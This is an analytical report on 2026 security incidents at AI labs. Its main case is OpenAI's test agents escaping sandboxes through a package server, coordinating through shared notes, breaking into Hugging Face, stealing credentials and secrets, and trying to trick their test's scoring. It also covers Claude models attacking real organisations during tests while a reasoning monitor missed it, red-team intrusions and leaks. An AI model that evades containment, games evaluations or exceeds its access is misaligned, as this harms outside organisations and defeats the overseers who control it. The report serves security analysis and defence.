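OpenAI's January limits on Codex's GitHub tokens did not stop Hacktron, because Codex used a token on the researchers' behalf and they did not need to steal one. Shorter-lived tokens would not have helped either, since Codex could get a new one for each task.

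Narrower access for each employee would have reduced the possible damage in all three later cases. The TanStack malware reached repositories that two employees could use, a token stolen from Codex carried its owner's permissions, and Hacktron could reach only what one employee's connection gave access to. After an intruder had copied everything, Grafana began dividing up its repositories and issuing short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. OpenAI could make the same changes before that happens to it, though its monorepo makes them harder.

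## OpenAI's own AI agents inside its research systems

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps) also broke into OpenAI's systems. Unlike Hacktron and the TanStack attackers, they started inside the company, on machines it used to train and test its own models. They took over an internal server, caused an outage there in early July, got back onto the internet a few days later and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to break into another company. On 19 July they got much further into OpenAI's own systems.

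### From a test to another company's servers

In July the agents were taking ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran them without the safeguards in customers' versions. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI kept the agents in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet.

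The sandboxes still needed software components, which they got from a package server, a machine that downloads components from the internet and passes on copies. OpenAI's server ran Artifactory, made by JFrog. The agents used the server to leave notes for one another and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers for processing datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents were still trying to pass the test. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it.

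On 13 July an agent also changed code in a private Hugging Face repository and opened a draft pull request. Nobody merged the change, but Hugging Face's automated tests ran the new code, which sent a signal over the network. Hacktron's edit twelve days later was to documentation, so it could not show whether the same would happen at OpenAI.

### The stored secrets and the boundaries that failed

The agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face break-in ended. A stored secret is a password, token or key that one program uses to prove its identity to another. When a program backs up a database overnight, no employee is there to type a password, so it fetches one from a secrets manager, a central store that should give each program only the secrets it needs. This is safer than leaving passwords scattered through the code, but an intruder who can read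 much of the store can impersonate many programs.

OpenAI names only a few of the 956 secrets, including master keys for the package server and credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with the sensor credentials might be able to interfere with that tool, although OpenAI doesn't report that the agents tried. The company says the activity didn't affect customer data or its products. It doesn't say what most of the secrets gave access to, so outsiders can't judge how close the agents came to model weights or training code.

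Losing a signing key is especially serious because whoever holds it can make new credentials. Agents stole the package server's signing key on 13 July and left it among files on the server. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found the key and used it to make themselves a new administrator credential. Deleting the first agents' accounts would not have kept the second group out. OpenAI needed to replace the key, but it didn't know about the theft until 19 July.

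Several internal boundaries had failed by then. The boundary between the sandboxes and the internet partly held. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent that tried to connect directly. The agent then went through the package server, which had its own internet connection, so blocking direct connections gave little protection.

Many sandboxes shared a single login to the package server, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could read and write the same files. Separate logins would have isolated the tests better and made it easier to see which agent was doing what.

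The package server was also poorly isolated from more important systems. Agents gained administrator rights over the group of machines that hosted it, and used credentials from the software that builds and tests OpenAI's code to open the secrets manager. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents first took over the underlying machine through a recently published Linux flaw, then accessed the credentials. But in OpenAI's timeline, the agents read the secrets at 14:43 UTC, more than an hour before the first recorded takeover of that machine. The order of these failures is therefore uncertain, and the agents may have had another way in.

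In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar says the case is more about containment than about the attacker, and thinks long-established security practices still decide the outcome. That is right about the shared login and the credentials that gave too much access. It fits the package server's flaws less well, because several were previously unknown and OpenAI could not have installed fixes for them, though it could have limited what the server could reach.

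### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What came to OpenAI's attention | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the shared notes, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the notes existed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
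| 5 July | After the outage, responders found that someone had administrator access to the package server | OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by the package server's accounts | Responders began to stop the tests five and a half hours later |
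| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and learned of the connection |

The best chance to intervene was on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The on-call staff understood that agents from a test were exchanging notes through the package server and using it to move around the network, but they advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI hasn't explained their reasoning. One plausible explanation is that security staff mostly look for outsiders, and an alert traced to the company's own hacking test seems to have an innocent cause.

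After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared login, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights and told JFrog about it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. But the rebuilt server could still reach the internet, and agents used it to get online again less than 47 hours after it came back into service.

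The people who handled the outage also lacked information that colleagues already had, a problem that better monitoring would not have solved. One team had seen the notes and the internet access in May, and the on-call staff had learned about the notes in June. The leaders of the July response either never heard about these discoveries or did not grasp their importance.

All three alerts came on a weekend, which may not have helped. One came on the Independence Day weekend, and the 19 July alert went off at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. OpenAI hasn't said whether it had fewer people on duty.

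Hugging Face learned of the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a detection system that uses AI to sort real warnings from noise. The company did not yet know whose agents they were or which model ran them. Even so, it did not react quickly. Agents first extracted confidential data from its servers early on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off their network access. Several security systems had produced warnings in the meantime, but nobody had put them together or raised their priority, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

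The number of warnings was part of the difficulty. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). A person who failed that often would usually give up, but agents can continue all weekend, leaving defenders to work out which few attempts mattered. The agents had also encoded much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken, although the logs contained all of them, noze reports.

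OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July.) Three days later, it contacted Hugging Face again to warn it about the credentials OpenAI's responders had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of its own break-in, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. The date it noticed that name isn't public. OpenAI made the connection nine days after its agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and might have taken longer if the two companies had not shared what they knew.

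The monitoring worked on 19 July, but the agents were faster than the people investigating them. The alert went off at 12:03 UTC, early enough to prevent some of the damage, since the agents did not read the 956 secrets until two hours and forty minutes later. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In the first hours of the next day, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

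Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI, which says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. The public review by METR and Redwood Research concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's investigation or its planned repairs. Evidence from Hugging Face supports the account of the break-in there. No independent public report supports the figure of 956 secrets, though OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

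### How OpenAI hardened its research systems

OpenAI cut the test environment off from the package server on 20 July and later removed the server from that environment. It also began restricting access to the weights of the research models involved. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything that used that family of models. But on 29 July it found one more version running, and a lab can't protect its weights properly without knowing where all the copies are.

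The longer-term plan changes how OpenAI separates its research machines. Model-written and other untrusted code must run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps it further from the real one. Two independent sets of network controls surround the riskiest work, and OpenAI is trying to prevent a compromised system from changing its own limits. Shared services also get stricter isolation, which addresses the most important failure in July. OpenAI also plans to use its own models to attack these defences regularly, because an unrelated change may open a gap in them.

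OpenAI already used AI to monitor the reasoning that many of its models write out as they work, but not during these tests. The plan in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also extends this monitoring to all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI made the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

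OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts may matter more than the monitors, because an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June nobody stopped the test. Under the rule, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. For the alert of 19 July, that would have meant a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also building tools that let responders stop a whole category of tests at once, and clarifying who has the authority to do so.

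These measures have slowed OpenAI's research. The company paused an important stage of training for its newest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. On 18 November OpenAI said that it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, and that the incident had shown that isolation alone was not enough, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

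### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs and reports three incidents in which Claude models broke into a total of three outside organisations. Anthropic explained that, because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner Irregular, the test setup was mistakenly connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions described an offline simulation. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the organisations had not noticed. Chan's headline is misleading because the internet connection was already open, as a correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* makes clear. The test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems,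 so the incidents reveal less about its internal defences than OpenAI's do. They do show how late a lab can discover what its models have done, since the earliest of the three dated from April. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, and partly withdrew its explanation. The faulty connection accounts for how the models got online, but they had also disregarded strong evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic's follow-up also gives a reason for caution about OpenAI's plan, because the new monitors Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the incident that worries it most. The monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

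### An inside start and an outside start

Hacktron's researchers began on a public forum and directed Claude towards a target they had chosen, while OpenAI's agents began on a research machine and chose Hugging Face without human direction. The two cases test different parts of OpenAI's defences.

Hacktron stopped at a pull request, so its work gave little idea of what an intruder could do with code running inside OpenAI. The agents' case gives some idea, because they started in a restricted sandbox and ended with administrator rights and hundreds of secrets. An outsider who ran code on a similar machine might have found a similar path, though probably not as easily. The agents had weeks to learn about the package server, far more computing power than most attackers can afford, and a research model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. It is also unknown whether OpenAI tests changes to its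 monorepo anywhere near these machines.

Hardening the research systems does little to protect staff accounts, as Hacktron's case shows. OpenAI was six days into its response to the agents, and stopped the last training of the research model, on the same Saturday that Hacktron entered an employee's account. Stricter sandboxes would not have prevented that, and monitoring the reasoning of AI tools probably would not have either. OpenAI already monitored most internal use of its coding agents this way, and nobody has reported that the monitoring detected Hacktron. Codex was properly doing what its user asked, but the user was an intruder. A company needs different monitoring to catch intruders using employees' accounts than to catch models misusing their access.

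OpenAI made two repairs in July. The first fixed a flaw in the package server but left the server online, and the agents soon got out again. The second narrowed the scope of the forum's login tokens, which protected ChatGPT even if the forum still had flaws. After a break-in, a defender should both fix the flaw and reduce what the compromised system can reach.

OpenAI's agents crashed a server and made thousands of failed attempts, whereas Hacktron used a few accounts for a few hours, so alarms that respond to volume could catch the agents and miss Hacktron. Axios reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in August that attackers will soon use groups of agents deliberately. Such attackers could start from outside, as Hacktron did, and be as persistent as OpenAI's agents. Neither case has shown whether someone with a stolen staff account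 could run code in OpenAI's research systems, so OpenAI would have to test this to prepare for such attacks.

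## Leaks and unauthorised model access at Anthropic

In less than four weeks in the spring of 2026, Anthropic left thousands of unpublished files open to the public, accidentally released the source code of one of its main products, and investigated a report that unauthorised people were using a model it had considered too dangerous for general release. None of these incidents required exploiting a software flaw. In October, a security company used AI agents to break in through business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. Anthropic therefore shares this kind of weakness with OpenAI, although what got out at Anthropic was mostly less valuable than what Hacktron could have reached at OpenAI.

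### The open data store

Anthropic runs its website with another company's content management system, which stores articles, pictures and documents and publishes some of them on web pages. The system treated every uploaded file as public unless somebody marked it private. Anyone could list and download these files without logging in, even those that no web page linked to. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 3,000 unpublished files were available this way, apparently because staff had forgotten to restrict some of them.

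Most of the files were leftover banners and logos. The more sensitive ones included plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The files also included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic later offered to selected organisations as Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), the draft described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. It said Anthropic would give defenders early access so they could strengthen their code before attackers had similar tools.

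Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found the documents. Fortune told Anthropic about the exposure on Thursday 26 March, and the company closed public access to the store that day. Fortune did not report when the exposure began. Because uploads were public by default, it could have begun when Anthropic first uploaded a confidential file.

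Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools had played no part. It described the files as early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. That seems fair, since a competitor would have learned about a coming product but not how to build it. "Human error" is a weaker explanation, because the system exposed a confidential file whenever somebody forgot a setting. If files had been private by default, forgetting the setting would not have exposed them.

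This mistake is common. Nolan says Google has also accidentally left internal documentation at public web addresses. Such files could once go unnoticed for a long time because few people would search thousands of addresses for something interesting. AI coding tools can now do that search, so companies have less time to fix the mistake before somebody finds it.

### The Claude Code source

Anthropic's next leak came within five days and was much larger. Developers install Claude Code from npm, the public software registry that the TanStack attackers used in May. Before publishing a program there, companies usually run its code through a bundler, which packs the files into a form that computers can run but people can hardly read. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code also included a source map, a debugging file that connects the packed code to the original.

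Chaofan Shou spotted the file and announced it on X. *Inside Claude Code* explains that the map worked as a key for decoding the program. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) adds that the file pointed to an archive of the complete source on Anthropic's own cloud storage. If so, Anthropic must also have made a second mistake by leaving the archive open to anyone with its address.

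The leaked code had more than 512,000 lines. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March, but Anthropic told Axios on 31 March that it had happened earlier that day. Anthropic soon removed the package, so it was probably available for about a day at most. By then, people had copied the code more than 40,000 times on GitHub, and Anthropic had no practical way to get it back.

Anthropic called the leak a packaging error and "not a security breach". That is accurate in that nobody broke in, but it makes little difference to a competitor reading the code. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Paz thought someone had probably taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, and that Anthropic denied this. The denial is not very reassuring, because if it is true, the normal safeguards failed to stop the release of half a million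 lines of source code.

Anthropic had also had a warning in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in a similar way. The company took that version down. Thirteen months later it promised "measures to prevent this from happening again", but its statement didn't specify them. One obvious measure would be an automatic check that blocks the publication of any package containing a source map.

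The leaked code was of a different kind from OpenAI's monorepo. It was the source code of Claude Code's harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and sets some limits on its behaviour. Customers already had this program on their computers in packed form, so a patient rival could have worked out much of it anyway. OpenAI publishes the source code of the command-line version of Codex, a competing product. Code for training models, which OpenAI's monorepo may well contain, never has to leave the company.

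Anthropic's leak exposed far more code to far more people, but Hacktron's access could have done more damage. Hacktron's access also let the researchers propose a change to OpenAI's code, while the leak gave nobody a way to alter Anthropic's original copy of Claude Code.

The harness could still help competitors improve their own coding tools, and it contained signs of unreleased features and further evidence of the coming model. Paz was more concerned that it revealed non-public details of how Anthropic's systems work, which could help a skilled attacker get around the company's safeguards. Customers can learn some of this by taking apart the packed program, but the original source makes the job much quicker.

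### Mythos through a contractor

In April Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people from a private online forum gained access to the model the same day and used it regularly afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that they gained access partly because one member worked for a contractor.

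The others had no special access, but the group knew how Anthropic had set up earlier models. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* describes how the group combined that knowledge with the contractor's access to guess where the new model was. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says they guessed its web address. The Tom's Hardware headline also credits knowledge from a data breach, though this was not necessarily Anthropic's own leak in March.

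A correct guess should not have been enough, because a server that receives a request for a restricted model can check whether the account has permission to use it. Either there was no such check or the contractor's access passed it, and the public accounts don't show which. The result resembles OpenAI's sign-in flaw, where a login meant for a discussion forum also opened ChatGPT, in that access a company had granted for one purpose worked for something much more sensitive.

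Bloomberg published on 21 April, so the group had been using the model for three weeks at most. Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter, and on screenshots and a live demonstration from the group. Anthropic then said it was "investigating a report" of access through a supplier's environment, according to VKTR. The wording suggests that the company learned of the problem from journalists, although it may already have had suspicions. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of any effect on its own systems. Its statement did not explain how it would prevent a repeat.

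The group could use Mythos Preview but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could cut off its access. Meta suffered a worse kind of loss in 2023, when someone posted the weights of its LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. It was worse because Meta could not disable those copies.

But some harms don't require the weights. A criminal can use a model to write an exploit and keep the exploit after losing access. Given Mythos Preview's results on ExploitGym, three weeks with it could have been very useful to such a person. Tom's Hardware reported that the group asked only for simple things such as websites and avoided cybersecurity. That is reassuring about this group, but Anthropic had meant to decide for itself whom to trust. A lab's ability to supervise its models also helps only if somebody notices that the wrong people are using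 them.

Of the three spring cases, only this one involved people deliberately getting around a restriction, and they relied mainly on an insider's access. Finding the data store took some knowledge of how websites fetch their files, and finding the Claude Code source required recognising a debugging file. None of the three cases required anything like the exploit that Claude wrote for Hacktron. Stricter limits on AI models' help with hacking would not have prevented any of them.

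### Cathedral's AI agents

The October break-in is a closer parallel to Hacktron's. Cathedral, the security company that OpenAI chose for its November testing sprint, tested Anthropic under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report. Cathedral was only a few months old, and its founders had worked at DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in the US government.

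Anthropic says Cathedral first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. It then turned to commercial programs that Anthropic uses for sales and administration, and its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. Most headlines gave only the 12-hour figure. If Anthropic is right about the earlier attempts, the whole effort took days, which is still a short time.

The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models, some business contacts and basic user account records. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Anthropic's assurance that the agents did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. The Slack messages are the main reason to doubt how much that assurance covers, because they could reveal as much about a new model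 as OpenAI's staff forum did in 2023.

*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral’s activity before they reported it". The spokesperson also said that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic informed federal officials and stopped using the affected programs until their suppliers confirmed repairs. There is no report that OpenAI, by contrast, noticed Hacktron before the researchers contacted it. But Anthropic may have missed much of Cathedral's activity, since the spokesperson said only that monitoring flagged "some" of it, and the alarm did not prevent the agents from reading sensitive messages.

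The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral says in its draft report that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it kept its data access to an absolute minimum.

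Both have reasons to argue as they do. Cathedral sells security to the US government, which had been in open conflict with Anthropic since the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic needs to reassure its customers. The best guide is probably Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He also thought that managing outside software is hard for every company, but that Anthropic could have done it better.

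| Case (2026) | How long it lasted | What outsiders obtained | Who revealed it | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data store | Start unknown, closed 26 March | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files | Two researchers and Fortune | Requests to a public system |
| Claude Code | About a day, but copies remain | Source code of a published product | Chaofan Shou | Spotting a debugging file |
| Mythos Preview | Up to three weeks before the report | Use of the model, not its weights | A source who spoke to Bloomberg | A contractor's access and a guess |
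| Cathedral | Cut off the same day, according to Anthropic | Staff messages, salaries and business contacts | Cathedral | AI agents exploiting software flaws |

### Why known incidents cannot rank the labs

Counting the cases would be a misleading way to judge whether Anthropic or OpenAI is safer, because the public hears only about incidents that somebody notices and reveals.

Suppose one lab has four incidents in a year and announces them all, while another has twelve, notices six and announces two. The public would know of more incidents at the first lab, even though the second had three times as many. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both given real examples of failing to notice incidents and of failing to announce them.

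Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests shows that what a lab knows about its own incidents depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after finding the January incident that its first scan had missed, the company searched roughly 481 million records and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious, whereas a lab that never searched could truthfully say it knew of none. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also described the incidents it had reported by the end of August as partly "a failure of operational security", though a less candid company might have blamed only its testing partner.

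Some thefts leave no trace in computer records. 凤凰网 reports that in October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee whom it accused of putting a recording device in an executive meeting room. If the accusation is true, better monitoring of OpenAI's code would not have revealed the device.

The labs' disclosure is just as uneven. OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 intrusion into its systems but promptly announced the TanStack theft. All four cases in the table became public because outsiders published them or took them to journalists, so they are weak evidence of how open Anthropic would have been if it had found them first. Anthropic did voluntarily disclose the incidents from its tests.

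Outsiders also examine some labs more closely than others. Hacktron picked OpenAI, and Cathedral reportedly picked Anthropic to draw attention to the security problems of leading American labs. Thousands of developers have Claude Code on their computers, and any of them might look inside a new version. A lab with less popular tools could make the same packaging mistake without anyone noticing. A short list of known incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would therefore not be good evidence that their security was better.

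The incidents also differ too much to be counted together. An image about somebody's parental leave and a link to a company's main code repository would each count as one exposure. A fairer comparison would have the same team attack each lab with the same time, rules and goal. Cathedral may come closest to being such a team, since OpenAI announced that it was working with the company a week after the Anthropic break-in became public. But Cathedral approached Anthropic from outside and is working with OpenAI's staff and models, so its results would not be directly comparable.

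## How the episode measures against security standards for AI labs

A fixed standard can show how strong an attacker a lab should withstand, even though counts of known incidents can't show which lab is safer. The most widely used standard for AI labs is in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It also described five security levels, each of which should stop the matching class of attacker, so a level 2 system should stop class 2 attackers.

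### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND defines each class by the people, time and money behind one operation. The last column below is a rough conversion into person-days (one person working for one day), with "several days" counted as five days, "several weeks" as four weeks, "several months" as four months and "years" as three years.

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to | Person-days |
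|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | 5 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for an easy target | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | 20 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million | 840 |
| 4 | Leading state hacking group | 100 | A year | $10 million | 25,000 |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 750,000 |

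The attacker classes differ in more than money and staff. Class 3 attackers already have major hacking infrastructure, and classes 4 and 5 can also draw on a state's legal protection and its ability to intercept communications. Insiders have far less money but are in class 3 because they start with access. RAND says security levels 1 to 4 would "likely" stop the corresponding class of attacker, but says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

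RAND deliberately left source code out of the 2024 report, partly because weights are easier to lock down than a lab's other secrets.

RAND filled much of that gap on 20 July 2026, three days before Hacktron started on OpenAI's forum. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five classes of attacker and adds a second set of five levels for unpublished methods, wherever they are stored, including in code. RAND consulted 20 experts and raised the number of attack routes to 44. The new levels supplement the old ones, and a lab may reasonably choose different levels for its weights and its methods, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods in the report's example.

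The paper also explains why methods deserve their own security levels. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing power to match its rivals.

### Where Hacktron fits

By resources, this was a class 2 operation on RAND's scale. Three people worked for three days, and the total of nine person-days is above the class 1 limit and less than half the class 2 limit. The token bill of under $3,000 is also between the two limits. Adding the researchers' time, estimated earlier at $12,000, brings the total to $15,000, which is over the class 2 limit but only 1.5% of the class 3 limit.

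Hacktron's team was more skilled than RAND's class 2 attacker, who is "broadly capable in information security". Its members have earned six-figure bounties, so they better fit class 3, which consists of experienced professionals. The 72-hour figure also excludes the earlier research that rootxharsh and colleagues describe.

RAND anticipated part of this objection. It warns that the cost of a single attack understates what well-equipped groups can do, because they paid for their tools and training long before. The warning is mainly about states, but it applies to Hacktron on a small scale.

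If each researcher spent one day a week on AI labs for three months, the missing preparation adds 39 person-days. Claude's work adds another 20, assuming a specialist would have taken four weeks to write the exploit. The total is 68 person-days, more than three times the class 2 figure but only 8% of the class 3 figure. Even with generous allowances for skill and AI, Hacktron's operation was far smaller than the ones level 3 should stop.

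It is harder to infer OpenAI's level from this, because a good system will sometimes fail. Suppose, using invented rates, that a repository that meets level 2 stops nine in ten operations like this one, while a weaker repository stops half. If OpenAI's repository was equally likely to be either kind, and the only team to try succeeded, the chance that it met level 2 would be about 17%. If five such teams had tried and only one had succeeded, the chance would be 68%. OpenAI has not said how many attempts it has blocked, so the break-in alone is weak evidence of its level.

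Comparing the episode with RAND's recommended measures is more informative, since the result doesn't depend on how many teams tried. This table matches the weaknesses from July with measures in the 2026 report and shows the level at which each measure first appears.

| Weakness in July | Relevant measure | Level |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT accepted the forum's login tokens | Secure authorisation for cloud services | 2 |
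| Many projects shared one repository | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it | 2 |
| The same repository had no internal read limits | Formal compartments that the login system enforces | 3 |
| Codex had standing access to GitHub | Privileged access only at the moment of need | 3 |
| Discourse's software contained an unfixed libheif | Audits of outside components | 3 |
| Codex worked on internal code from the cloud | No AI coding assistants that run elsewhere | 4 |

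OpenAI's main repository therefore probably fell short of level 3 in July, and the login tokens suggest a gap at level 2. The second row is less certain, because the main repository might satisfy the need-to-know rule if OpenAI keeps its most valuable training methods in a separate one, though the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources said otherwise.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated several kinds of attack as feasible even for class 1 amateurs, including those that exploit faulty configurations or compromised software components. Hacktron exploited a faulty configuration and an outdated component, which is similar to a compromised one. The report attributes the success of such attacks mainly to the defender's failures of people and process. Trent reached much the same conclusion about OpenAI two months later when he called the missing protections "table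 stakes".

The last row of the table would be awkward for OpenAI. The report warns that coding assistants with broad access to a company's code can expose restricted material to people without permission to see it, and level 4 bans assistants that don't run locally. OpenAI sells such an assistant, Codex, and wants its own engineers to use it. It could run an isolated copy for sensitive work, but it would lose the connections that make Codex convenient.

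### Weights, and what AI changes

Hacktron did not reach any weights, which is a good reason not to use the case to grade OpenAI's protection of them. That protection could be at level 3 or higher for all anyone outside the company knows. RAND's level 2 for weights already requires a lab to keep them on servers and off laptops, which removes many of the routes that work against code. The comparison with the 2026 levels still holds even though Hacktron did not reach any weights.

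A harder objection is that AI may make RAND's classes out of date, because a single hacker with $10,000 can now buy AI help that did not exist when RAND defined them. RAND scored the feasibility of each attack in 2024 and noted that some scores might change substantially.

RAND's definitions can accommodate some of this. They describe operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" those of a certain number of people, so a person whose AI agents do the work of ten experts belongs in class 3, regardless of budget. The levels would still make sense, but many more people could carry out a class 3 operation. A lab that chose level 2 because no syndicate was interested in it would have to reconsider that choice.

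Hacktron's case doesn't show that this has happened yet, since the operation was well below class 3 even with Claude's work included. It is better evidence that cheap exploits could increase the number of teams attempting attacks long before any of them matches a syndicate. RAND's scores are for a single operation, and RAND points out that the risk adds up when many groups try. If each small team has a 5% chance of getting in, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent teams will succeed.

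### What the labs promise

Each of the three large American labs has published a safety framework that ties how well it will protect its models to what they can do. All three frameworks cover model weights much more than code.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability before releasing it. For a "Critical" model, safeguards must be in place during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. So the people who decide whether protection is good enough all answer to OpenAI. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was replacing this framework after its Astra model came close to a critical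 threshold for cyberattacks.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to satisfy regulators and published it on 28 May, 58 days before Hacktron got in. It names model weights, training data and customer data as critical assets. It does not name source code, but the word "including" means the list may not be complete. The protections it specifies for unreleased weights are encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. Staff accounts come under general promises to manage access tightly and to control risks from networks, devices and personnel.

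This second document does describe outside checks. OpenAI says it aligns its security programme with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security risks, and undergoes SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's stated controls worked over several months. These audits are useful, but an auditor normally checks the controls a company has described. If nobody at OpenAI had written down that a forum token must not give access to ChatGPT, an auditor might never have tested for it.

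Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* specifies more clearly which attackers its security measures are meant to stop. Its ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic put into effect in May 2025, aims to prevent most criminals and other non-state groups from stealing model weights. It does not cover the most sophisticated insiders or state operations aimed at Anthropic. Under ASL-3, staff accounts matter because they can lead to the weights, so a breach like Cathedral's, which reached no weights, might not violate the standard. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances, and treats many of its security plans as goals instead of binding commitments.

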